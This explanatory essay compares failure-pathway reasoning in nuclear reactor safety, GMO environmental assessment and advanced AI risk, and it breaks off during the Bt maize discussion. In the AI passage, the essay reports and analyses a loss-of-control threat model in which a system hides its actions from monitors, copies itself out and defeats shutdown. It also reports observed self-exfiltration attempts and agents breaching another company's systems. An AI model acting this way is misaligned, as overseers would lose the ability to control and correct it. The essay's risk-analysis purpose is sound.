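# Failure pathways and speculative scenarios in risk assessment: nuclear power, genetically modified organisms and advanced AI

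## What it means to state how a harm would happen

Risk assessment means working out, before an accident, what harm an activity could cause, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Engineers do this for reactors and aircraft, and biologists do it for genetically modified organisms, which are plants, animals or microbes whose genes people have altered with laboratory techniques. More recently, researchers and governments have begun to do it for advanced AI, meaning systems that can carry out a wide variety of tasks, some with little supervision.

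In all three fields, assessors usually begin by describing how the harm would come about. A failure pathway describes this as a chain of events from a first cause to the harm, with each link set out so that an outsider can check it separately. Assessors of reactors and modified crops have settled methods for writing these chains down. Many of the harms people fear from AI depend on abilities that systems may only have later, which leaves gaps in the chain, and there is no agreement on how much weight a chain with gaps deserves.

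The terms need defining first, because specialists have used them loosely. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis appointed a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, whatever the likelihood. Risk covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. For example, *Hazard vs. Risk*, by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes a shark in the sea as a hazard and swimming with one as a risk.

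In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the source of most later definitions, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) used the ocean to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone crossing it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a large liner. They wrote the relation as risk = hazard / safeguards, more as a symbol than as a calculation. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero. Knowledge is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't.

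### The triplet

For Kaplan and Garrick, to analyse a risk is to answer three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer to all three is a triplet, and the risk is the set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the damage it would do. The risk is the whole table of N rows, one for each scenario, with these three values as columns.

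This differs from the common formula in which risk is probability times consequence. Multiplying gives the same risk for one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, because each comes to one expected death, but few people regard the two as the same. Kaplan and Garrick keep probability and consequence in separate columns. To graph the result, they sort the rows by severity and plot, for each level of damage, the total probability of all scenarios at least that bad. The curve shows rare disasters that an average would hide.

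In *Risk*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still defines risk as the combined answer to the three questions. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, the agency's traditional approach to reactor safety covered only two of them: what can go wrong, and what the consequences would be. In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick define the hazard as the table without its likelihood column.

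The scenario has to come first because the other two columns, probability and damage, describe it. "A reactor accident" is too vague to have a probability. Kaplan and Garrick note that even "pipe break" covers many kinds and sizes of break, each with slightly different damage.

The scenario also determines how the probabilities combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cooling pipe breaks once in a thousand years of reactor operation and that the emergency pumps fail to start one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 years. If one earthquake can cause both, they may coincide far more often, and an analyst finds the shared cause only by writing out how each failure would happen. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make this case about AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They complain that most published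 estimates of AI risk actually measure what a model can do. In their account, a capability score is an input to a risk model. It describes the hazard but leaves out who would use the capability, against what, and which defences would hold.

Kaplan, who called the search for scenarios "part science and a large part art", advised starting with a description of the plan, the course of events in which everything works. Every risk scenario then departs from the plan at some initiating event and continues until it reaches an end state. Analysts can work forward from the initiating event by drawing an event tree, or backward from the end state by drawing a fault tree.

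### From explicit pathway to speculative scenario

Scenarios differ in how much of the chain anyone has written down and checked. Three grades cover the range:

1. Every link is something that people have observed or can derive from tested theory.
2. The scenario states every link, but some links remain untested.
3. The scenario states only the end state, a named harm with no account of how the world gets there.

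A speculative scenario describes a harm but leaves at least one link in the causal chain unstated, untested or dependent on something that does not yet exist. One such link is enough to make a scenario speculative, though some scenarios are more speculative than others. Safety engineers use an older, rougher distinction. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand separate the worst-case scenario, the most damaging one that is physically possible, from the worst credible scenario, the most damaging one that is "plausible or reasonably believable". This definition does not specify whose belief counts as reasonable. Grading each link at least lets people see which one they disagree about.

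A capability assumption is a premise that a technology will do something it cannot do today. Whether a link needs one is separate from how well the link has been tested or understood. Many links need no new capability and are untested because nobody has run the experiment. Some things that do not exist yet are also well understood. Physicists, for example, can say a good deal about reactor designs that nobody has built.

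The pipe break is an example of the top grade. A cooling pipe breaks, the emergency pumps fail, the fuel overheats and melts, and radioactive material escapes. Engineers have seen pipes break and pumps fail, the heating follows from tested physics, and no link requires a new capability.

A proposed genetically modified crop might carry a gene that lets it survive a weedkiller. If its pollen reached a wild relative at the edge of the field, the cross produced fertile seed, and the offspring kept the gene and spread, farmers would lose a cheap way to control a weed. Assessors would write out this chain in problem formulation, the step in which they name what they want to protect and how the crop could harm it. Biologists can test each link, but they will not yet have tested all of them for a new crop in a new region, so the scenario belongs in the middle grade. It again needs no capability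 assumption, because every step is ordinary plant biology.

The AI example is loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In the AI field, a threat model is an account of who or what could cause a severe harm and by which steps. A threat model for loss of control might run as follows. Training leaves a system with a goal its developers did not intend. People deploy it with access to networks and computing power. The system hides its actions from those who monitor it, copies itself to machines its developers cannot reach, and defeats every attempt to shut it down.

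Researchers have seen versions of the earlier links. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempted self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model trying to copy itself out of its developer's systems) among the behaviours observed in controlled experiments. Outside the laboratory, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in the summer of 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, examined the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

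People stopped the incident, so the last steps in the chain, which depend on an assumption about what AI systems will be able to do, remain unobserved. In February 2026, before the breach, Bengio and colleagues had judged that AI systems could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. In its later brief, the panel neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. The scenario belongs in the middle grade, and its assumption about future ability looks smaller than it did in February.

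These grades apply to individual scenarios, not to whole fields. "A reactor could poison a continent" and "AI could kill everyone" both get the lowest grade as stated, and each moves up only when someone supplies the steps that lead to the harm.

### Chance and ignorance

A scenario's grade measures how much people know about its chain of events, not how probable the scenario is. A large meteorite striking a reactor gets the top grade even though it is extremely improbable. A scenario with three untested links may prove to be common once somebody tests them.

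*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) builds a scale for AI evidence that depends on this distinction. The paper reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rates whether each study measured the right thing, covered its full scope and would carry over to real use. Its overall verdict is "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues stress that this means supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws, and does not mean "unlikely". They rate autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. The AI systems in the reviewed studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdicts describe an older generation.

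Kaplan and Garrick put both frequency and probability into one table. They use "frequency" for how often something happens over repeated trials, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. If you know that one coin is fair and that another may be bent, but not which way, you would give heads an even chance on the next toss of either. Over 10,000 tosses, you can be confident that the share of heads will be very close to half for the fair coin, but almost any share is possible for the other. The uncertainty about the fair coin is due to chance, and studying the coin further will not remove it. The uncertainty about the other coin's share of heads is mostly ignorance, which a few hundred tosses would remove.

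A single number for the next toss conceals the difference. Kaplan and Garrick therefore replaced the probability in each row with a curve:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

where φᵢ is the frequency of scenario i and pᵢ(φᵢ) shows how confident the analyst is in each possible value of it. A component with decades of failure records has a narrow curve. For AI the curves are wide. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to the lack of historical data and to the way developers make these systems, by fitting enormous numbers of internal settings to data, which leaves them without a blueprint that would explain the behaviour.

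### Completeness

Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If anyone had asked him beforehand whether reaching into the mailbox was risky, he would have said of course not. The table of scenarios behind that answer had no row for the snake, and improving the other rows would not have helped him.

Completeness is the extent to which an assessment's list of pathways includes all those that matter. Critics questioned the completeness of the Reactor Safety Study, the American assessment of reactor accidents published in 1975. In Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, possible scenarios are infinite and any list is finite, so the worry is about the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this but reject the conclusion that society should not build reactors, because any alternative also needs a risk analysis, which will also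 be incomplete. Their reply seems partly right, but it depends on the missing scenarios being about equally bad whichever option society picks. Someone who thinks that one technology could end in ruin and its alternatives could not has no reason to accept that premise.

They proposed adding a row, N + 1, for all other scenarios and estimating it from evidence like the rest. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a university textbook, describes the extra row as common practice. The evidence is that no unlisted accident has happened yet, and assessors weigh it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If unlisted accidents arrive at a steady rate φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). A long record without one is therefore strong evidence only against high rates. At a rate of one a century, the chance of a thousand reactor-years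 without an unlisted accident is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so that rate is almost ruled out. At one in 100,000 years, the chance is e^(−0.01), or 0.99, so that rate is hardly less credible than before. For a technology with no operating record, T is close to zero, so the estimate for the extra row is essentially what the assessor believed at the start.

Kaplan and Garrick point out that the count for "other" is always zero, because analysts would have moved any such accident onto the list once it occurred. This is another weakness of the method, since the count stays at zero however often accidents surprise the analysts. A fairer test would compare each accident with the list as it stood before the accident.

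### Five views of an incomplete pathway

No list of failure pathways is complete, so the practical dispute is over what to do when a pathway has gaps. Regulators of nuclear power and genetically modified crops mostly work from explicit pathways, writing down the accident sequences or testing the steps to harm before they judge the technology. Defenders of strong precaution hold that society should act without waiting for a pathway when the possible harm is ruin. Some people who fear advanced AI argue that the danger comes from capability itself, and that a sufficiently able system with the wrong goals would find a route nobody had listed. Sceptics answer that AI catastrophe scenarios rest on too many untested assumptions to guide policy. A group of risk modellers thinks the gaps can be filled by breaking AI scenarios into steps and gathering evidence on each.

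They disagree about whether lists of pathways include the accidents that actually happen, whether an assessment may assume capabilities that do not yet exist, and whether the same reasoning would also justify rejecting technologies that most people accept.

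## Nuclear power: every accident sequence must be written down

Nuclear engineers expect anyone who makes a claim about reactor risk to write down the sequence of failures behind it. This applies equally to critics who call a reactor dangerous and owners who call it safe. American regulators took about 25 years to reach this view, and much of the case for it comes from their experience with the alternatives.

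They began with distance. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, set up a committee of outside experts to review reactor safety. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the committee's formula for the empty land that a reactor needed around it:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A 250-megawatt reactor therefore needed five miles. The committee argued that, without knowing how reactors might fail, it could only keep people away from all of them. The formula soon proved unworkable, even at Hanford, the remote site in Washington State where the government made plutonium. A large modern plant, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need more than 17 miles.

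### The maximum credible accident

The AEC came to rely instead on the maximum credible accident, which engineers later renamed the design-basis accident. A designer listed the credible events that could damage the fuel and release radiation, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe or the loss of electricity from outside the plant. The plant then needed safety features that could cope with each event. Designers could leave out a meteor strike because engineers did not consider it credible. Engineers judged which events were credible without calculating probabilities.

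With so few reactors running, designers had little else to rely on, and the list gave them a definite target. But they could ignore an event that only just missed the list, even though one that only just made it could shape the whole plant. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, found this arbitrary. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes his 1967 proposal to consider the whole range of accidents and limit the probability of each size of release. Farmer made the limit especially strict for large releases because he believed that the public minded one big accident more than many small ones.

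The AEC could manage without accident probabilities as long as it trusted the containment, the sealed building around a reactor, to hold whatever happened inside. That trust ended in 1966, when experts reviewing two large reactors, in Illinois and New York, realised that a melted core might burn through the steel reactor vessel and breach the containment. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and a larger reactor produces more of it. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after engineers' joke that the molten mass would melt its way to China.

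Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero". Afterwards the industry could only argue that a severe accident was very unlikely, and it had no accepted way of showing how unlikely.

Experts disagreed widely about how often emergency shutdown systems would fail. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that they failed about once in every thousand attempts. Each year most plants had a disturbance that required a shutdown, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect about one failure a year. General Electric put the odds of failure below one in 400 trillion, and all four reactor makers maintained that such a failure was not credible. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Epler had allowed for a single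 defect that disables every backup at once, which had already happened to the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. A disagreement this large could go unnoticed as long as engineers only had to classify an event as credible or not.

The AEC also left the worst accidents, which it called Class 9, out of its environmental reviews because it considered them too improbable. In 1973 White House officials passed on the Environmental Protection Agency's objection that if the AEC was telling the world that such accidents were incredible, "they should tell the world why they think so". This seems the best argument for written sequences, because outsiders cannot check the claim that an accident is incredible without seeing which failures would have to coincide. The regulator, by then the NRC, revised its policy only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in *Nuclear Power Plant Accident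 Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act*.

### Event trees and fault trees

The idea of a written chain predated these disputes. In 1953 General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford proposed treating a reactor disaster as a "chain of events" of small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts would study each one separately and combine the results into a probability. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not produce realistic figures. As Bartel recounts, its staff struggled to imagine all the ways a reactor could fail. The statisticians and engineers also did not know each other's fields.

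Both groups needed to diagram the chains in a form that either could read. Engineers at Bell Labs devised such a form, the fault tree, in 1962 for the American missile programme. Reactor analysts later combined fault trees with event trees, and the two form the core of probabilistic risk assessment.

Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, works through a simple event tree in which a pipe connected to the reactor vessel breaks (A). An automatic system should then shut the reactor down (B). Either of two emergency pumps (C and D) can replace the lost water, and another system has to go on removing heat (E). The tree divides at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. Analysts label a path with the letters of everything that went wrong along it:

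| Path | What fails after the pipe breaks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Core stays cool |
| AE | Long-term heat removal | Core damage |
| AC | First pump, but the second works | Core stays cool |
| ACE | First pump and long-term heat removal | Core damage |
| ACD | Both pumps | Core damage |
| AB | Automatic shutdown | Analysts continue on a separate tree |

Analysts add up the frequencies of the damage paths, including any that continue from AB, to get the frequency of core damage from this kind of break. They then do the same for every other initiating failure on their list.

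Each branch needs a probability, but many safety systems have failed too rarely for anyone to measure one directly. Analysts instead calculate it with a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the component failures that could cause it. If several causes must occur together, analysts join them with an AND gate and, if the causes are independent, multiply their probabilities. If any one cause is enough, they use an OR gate and add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

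Suppose the failure is that no emergency water reaches the core. Both pumps have to fail, so the two pump failures go under an AND gate. Each pump fails if its switch is faulty, its power supply fails, a valve in its suction pipe stays shut or somebody has serviced it wrongly, so those four causes go under an OR gate. In this invented example, the switch causes two failures in 1,000 attempts to start a pump, the power supply three, the valve four and bad maintenance one. That makes ten failures in 1,000 attempts, or 1 in 100.

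### When both pumps fail for the same reason

Now suppose that the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. If the pumps fail independently, the frequency of path ACD is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per year

A shared cause changes the result. One crew may service both pumps and make the same mistake on each. In that case a tenth of each pump's failures, the maintenance failures, disable both pumps together. The chance that both fail is now about

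1/1,000 + (9/1,000 × 9/1,000) = 1.081/1,000

The first term is the chance of the shared mistake, and the second is the chance that the pumps fail separately for other reasons. Multiplying by the frequency of the pipe break gives an accident frequency of about 1 in 900,000 per year. Each pump still fails 1 time in 100, but the accident is about eleven times as frequent as before.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it limits the benefit of adding another pump. If failures were independent, a third pump would make the accident a hundred times rarer, at 1 in a billion. If the same crew services all three pumps and repeats its mistake on each, the third pump only reduces the chance of an accident from about 1 in 900,000 to about 1 in a million. A different kind of pump or a different crew would help more.

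An analyst who draws the fault tree carefully will probably notice a shared power line, because it appears under both pumps. A shared maintenance crew is easier to miss, and its effect is hard to measure. In this example, the crew's mistake disables both pumps about once in 1,000 attempts, so engineers would need records of several thousand attempts to see it happen more than a few times.

### The Reactor Safety Study

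By the early 1970s the AEC badly needed a credible figure for the risk. WASH-740, a government study from 1957, had estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. It had no method for calculating the probability and relied on a poll of experts, some of whom refused to give a number. A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. One attempt to estimate the probability put the rate of major accidents at no more than one per 500 reactor-years, while another gave odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC did not publish the update.

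In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead a new study. According to Wellock, the commission's general manager hoped the study would bury WASH-740. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, resisted any study of consequences until May 1973, when Rasmussen offered a rough estimate that the chance of a core melt with serious health effects was one in a million. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, so this figure was mostly judgement.

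The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took 80 people a total of 70 person-years and cost about $4 million. The team analysed two reactors in detail, one of each main American type. They used event trees to define thousands of possible accident sequences and fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems involved would fail. They then estimated the harm to people nearby from 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data.

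The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year of a meltdown somewhere in the country. Most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant, because the containment would trap much of the radioactive material or the ground would absorb it. The team estimated that each plant had a 1 in 100 million chance per year of an accident that would kill 1,000 or more people within about a year.

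The new estimate was about 50 times higher than the one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown that AEC officials had long assumed. Small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures unexpectedly contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which designers had treated as the worst credible accident. General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps, but no one had been able to rank them. Writing the pathways down here made the danger look greater and showed engineers where to reduce it, although people sometimes suspect that a demand for pathways is a way of dismissing a danger.

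The team admitted that it had "no way of proving" that its list was complete, but defended the list by reasoning backward from the harm. Analysts knew where all the radioactive material in a plant was. A large release could happen only if the fuel melted, and they understood the physical processes that could melt it. Any accident they had overlooked would therefore still have to go through a stage they had studied. This argument is more persuasive than a long list of accidents because it covers causes nobody has thought of, but it cannot show how often those causes occur or whether one of them could disable several safeguards together.

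A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 exposed one such gap. The study's draft, published the previous August, contained no probability for a large electrical fire. The team estimated one only after the fire, when it added the sequence to the final version. NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) records that the addition made no significant difference to the results, which is some reassurance about the total risk estimate.

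### The Lewis review

The study's executive summary presented the results with great confidence, putting the chance that a reactor accident would kill any particular person living near a plant at 1 in 5 billion per year. It also said that 100 reactors were no more likely than a meteor to cause an accident with 1,000 deaths. Critics objected to comparing such uncertain estimates with well-measured risks like plane crashes. The NRC had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. After a complaint from Congress, it appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

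Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the combination of event trees and fault trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. They could not tell whether the estimate for a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. The team had allowed for an error of a factor of five in either direction, which would put the true figure between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. The reviewers did not have time to work out a better factor.

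They gave several reasons. Failure data were often sparse, and some of the statistics were wrong. The team had no adequate way to quantify common-cause failures. It had also applied its results for two reactors to 98 others without allowing for the differences between them. For example, one of the two had an automatic pump control that many reactors of the time lacked, and this control made a core melt ten times less likely in one type of accident.

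Lewis later said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk. He agreed with the interviewer that this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

Even the study's defenders agreed that it had understated the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the Lewis report with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, and that its error range was too narrow by a factor of 13.

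No list of accident sequences can be complete, so Lewis and colleagues asked analysts for reasonable assurance that the sequences they left out added little to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the total risk. No new sequence had met that threshold between 1975 and 1978, although some of the group had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others concluded that missing sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor but not by ten. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than operating experience alone could establish. American reactors had then run for only several hundred reactor-years, far too few to confirm a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years.

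The NRC accepted the findings. In January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. The same statement supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, although the press reported it as a rejection of the study. Staff could use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but they could not base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

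This distinction is still sound. If the same gap in the data affects two designs, an analyst may be wrong about the risk of both and still be right about which is safer. The comparison is less reliable when a common cause threatens only one of them.

### How regulators use the method now

NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* says the accident at Three Mile Island, two months after the policy statement, revived the method. NRC staff now use it to decide when to send a special inspection team and to grade the safety violations that inspectors find. If a pump was out of order for six months, for example, analysts set its chance of working to zero and calculate how much the risk of core damage rose.

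Plant owners do the same calculation as the NRC and get very different answers. Lochbaum compared the two sets of estimates for ten serious violations since 2000 and found that the industry's averaged 12.7 percent of the NRC's. The sample probably exaggerates the gap, because it includes only violations that the NRC had placed in its two highest categories and so leaves out cases where the agency's own estimate was low. Still, the closest pair of estimates differed by a factor of two. Disagreements that large support the 1979 caution about taking any single figure at face value.

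The law now requires this kind of analysis for new plants. Under NRC rules that predate 2026, a company seeking approval for a reactor design must describe a probabilistic risk assessment of the design. Before applying to renew a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, the holder must extend the assessment to "all initiating events", which presumably means all those that analysts have been able to identify.

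In March 2026 the agency published another set of rules, Part 53, for reactors of any design. These rules, set out in NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April. They are optional, and companies can still use the older licensing routes, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*, in the government's online code of regulations, allows companies to use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk or a combination of the two. Whichever they choose, they must look for possible failures, internal and external hazards, and anything else that could contribute to an accident sequence.

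The sequences must range from events that engineers expect to see to very unlikely ones, and must include equipment failures, human errors and hazards from inside and outside the plant. CustomsMobile's *§ 53.240* (2026) also requires companies to analyse at least one design-basis accident, so the new approach keeps part of the old one. NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* gives guidance on how to identify the sequences. NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (June 2026) extends the approach to later changes to a plant. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a faster route for very small reactors, with safety requirements in proportion to the hazard.

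Analysts may still miss some accident sequences. Regulators guard against these mainly through defence in depth, building several layers of protection so that no single failure releases radiation. The contents list in Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 53* includes a separate section on it. A containment building can hold back radioactive material whether or not anyone foresaw why the fuel would melt. To that extent, nuclear regulators also take precautions against accidents that no one has written down.

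But the layers have to be independent, and in 1966 engineers discovered that two of the most important, the cooling and the containment, were not. If the cooling failed in a large reactor, the melting core could destroy the containment too. The engineers discovered this by working out, step by step, what would happen after the cooling failed.

Part 53 also allows for designs with little or no operating history, for which analysts will have far fewer failure records than Rasmussen's team had for pumps and valves. Lewis and colleagues advised that analysts in such cases should still map the accident sequences, but state the limits of their knowledge and resist pressure to put numbers on what they cannot quantify.

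## Genetically modified organisms: each step to harm becomes a test

An engineer can list a reactor's pumps and valves and ask how each might fail. Assessors of genetically modified organisms have no such list for a maize field, and nobody designed the insects and weeds around it, so they start with what people want to protect. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted this approach, called problem formulation, for ecological risks in 1998. A 2018 directive made it compulsory for modified organisms in the EU, as Devos, Craig and colleagues (2019) explain in *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments*.

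### From a protection goal to a test

Protection goals come from law and are usually too broad to measure. The OECD's guidance *Environmental considerations for risk/safety assessment for the release of transgenic plants* uses the example of sustaining "ecosystem services". Assessors might narrow this to pollination, and then to something they can count, such as how many honeybees survive.

The assessors then list the harms the crop could cause and describe at least one pathway to each. For each step in a pathway, they write a risk hypothesis, a testable statement that the step will not occur. They decide what data they need only after writing these hypotheses.

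*Problem formulation*, a set of slides by Glandorf, a retired assessor from the Dutch public health institute, works through the pathway from Bt maize to a decline in butterflies. Bt maize carries a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produces a toxin that kills certain caterpillars.

| Step towards harm | Risk hypothesis | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The maize makes toxin in its pollen | The pollen contains no toxin | Check the applicant's data |
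| Wind carries the pollen | Wind does not carry it | Use existing studies |
| Pollen lands on the butterfly's food plant | It does not land there | Use existing studies |
| Caterpillars eat it | They do not eat it | Use existing studies, or survey whether caterpillars are feeding when maize sheds pollen |
| The dose harms enough of them to reduce the population | The dose is too small | Feed caterpillars Bt pollen and ordinary pollen and compare |

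Science cannot determine what counts as harm. In British field trials of weedkiller-tolerant crops, researchers found fewer weeds in some of the modified crops and treated this as damage to biodiversity. Raybould (2006), in *Problem formulation and hypothesis testing for environmental risk assessments*, objected that farmers are trying to get rid of weeds. More data on weeds would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what farmland is for. Devos and colleagues complain that governments often leave such questions open, so assessors have no standard for judging their results.

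### Why one failed step is enough

Every step in a pathway has to happen, so the whole chain cannot be more probable than its least probable step:

P(A and B and C) ≤ the smallest of P(A), P(B) and P(C)

If wind carries pollen to the food plant in at most one field in a million, that route can lead to harm in at most one field in a million. This holds even if the steps share a cause, so a biologist who relies on one very improbable step does not need to assume that the steps are independent, unlike the reactor analysts who multiplied the failure rates of two pumps. Devos and colleagues conclude that once assessors have shown one step to be highly unlikely, they do not need to examine the others.

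The argument rules out only one pathway, because caterpillars that are never exposed to the pollen might still eat the leaves. It also depends on how reliable the test is. If there is a 5 percent chance that an experiment missed a real effect, the assessors cannot claim that the step is a one-in-a-million event.

Raybould, who worked for the seed and pesticide company Syngenta, based his account of testing on Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper pointed out that a single contrary observation can refute a general law, but no number of observations can prove one. Observations of a crop therefore cannot prove that it is safe. Assessors can, however, state that a step necessary for harm will not happen and then try hard to make it happen.

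This is why assessors often prefer unrealistic experiments. In the first round, they may feed insects more than ten times the concentration of toxin found in the plant. To find out whether a crop can breed with a wild relative, Raybould suggests pollinating the plants by hand and rescuing the embryos in a laboratory. If this produces no hybrids, hybrids are very unlikely to form in a field. If it does, the researchers have found a hazard, and they run more realistic tests to learn how often it would matter.

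Raybould is stricter about data that bear on no pathway and argues that regulators should not ask for them. In the 1990s biologists studied the pollination of oilseed rape intensively but had no theory for predicting from their measurements how far genes would spread. He also thinks that surplus studies do harm. Companies run them in case a regulator asks, then repeat them for every later product, and the thicker files make the crops look more dangerous. The cost of these studies keeps out small firms and public laboratories. He dismisses worries about "unknown unknowns" because they provide no hypothesis to test.

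Syngenta stood to gain from submitting less data to regulators, although that does not make the argument wrong. Raybould seems right that a measurement cannot rule out a pathway to harm unless someone has said beforehand which result would count against it. But assessors also have to find the pathways, and observing a field without a specific hypothesis can help them do so. Raybould accepts monitoring after approval only if it tests a clear hypothesis, which would exclude much of this observation.

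### Comparison with the conventional crop

Ordinary maize also sheds pollen and changes the soil, so assessors compare the modified plant with an unmodified one that is as closely related as possible. They investigate the differences, and use the variation among existing varieties to judge whether a difference is large. This makes the list of pathways much shorter and easier to complete, because it only has to cover what the modification adds, rather than every effect of a maize field.

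The result depends on what the modified crop is compared with, and the OECD guidance acknowledges that countries have not agreed on a suitable comparator. Bt maize appears less harmful to butterflies when compared with maize sprayed with insecticide, which also kills butterflies, than when compared with unsprayed maize. Before Bt maize, American farmers sprayed some maize and left some unsprayed, because spraying against the main pest, the European corn borer, was hard to time.

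Comparison also raises the question of why only some plants need an assessment. Breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and Raybould points out that most countries do not regulate the resulting plants. *Revisiting Risk Governance of GM Plants* describes the 2001 directive and 2003 regulation that require an assessment for modified plants in the EU. A 2018 court ruling confirmed that these rules cover gene-edited plants. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced, but not those edited to tolerate weedkillers. Excluding these plants from the exemption makes sense because a gene for tolerance can spread to weeds however the breeder obtained it.

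### Bt maize and the monarch butterfly

When the EPA approved the first Bt maize in 1995, it foresaw no unreasonable harm to butterflies because it expected few to encounter the pollen. Regulators knew that a toxin meant for moth caterpillars could also kill butterfly caterpillars. According to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, they were mainly concerned with endangered species, such as the Karner blue, which they judged to be at low risk. The monarch was common, so their protection goals led them to omit it despite the known hazard.

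In May 1999, Losey, Rayor and Carter (1999) reported in *Transgenic pollen harms monarch larvae* that they had raised monarch caterpillars in a laboratory on leaves of milkweed, the only plant the caterpillars eat. They dusted some leaves with Bt pollen and some with ordinary maize pollen, and left the rest undusted. The caterpillars on Bt pollen ate less and grew more slowly, and after four days their survival rate was little more than half that of the caterpillars on ordinary pollen.

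The experiment had weaknesses. Nobody measured the dose, the caterpillars had nothing else to eat, and the ordinary pollen came from a different variety of maize, which may have accounted for some of the difference. But it was a reasonable first-round test under harsh conditions, and it found a hazard. The lead researcher warned against drawing conclusions about wild monarchs, but newspapers reported that farmers' maize was killing the butterflies, and the European Commission froze approvals of Bt maize.

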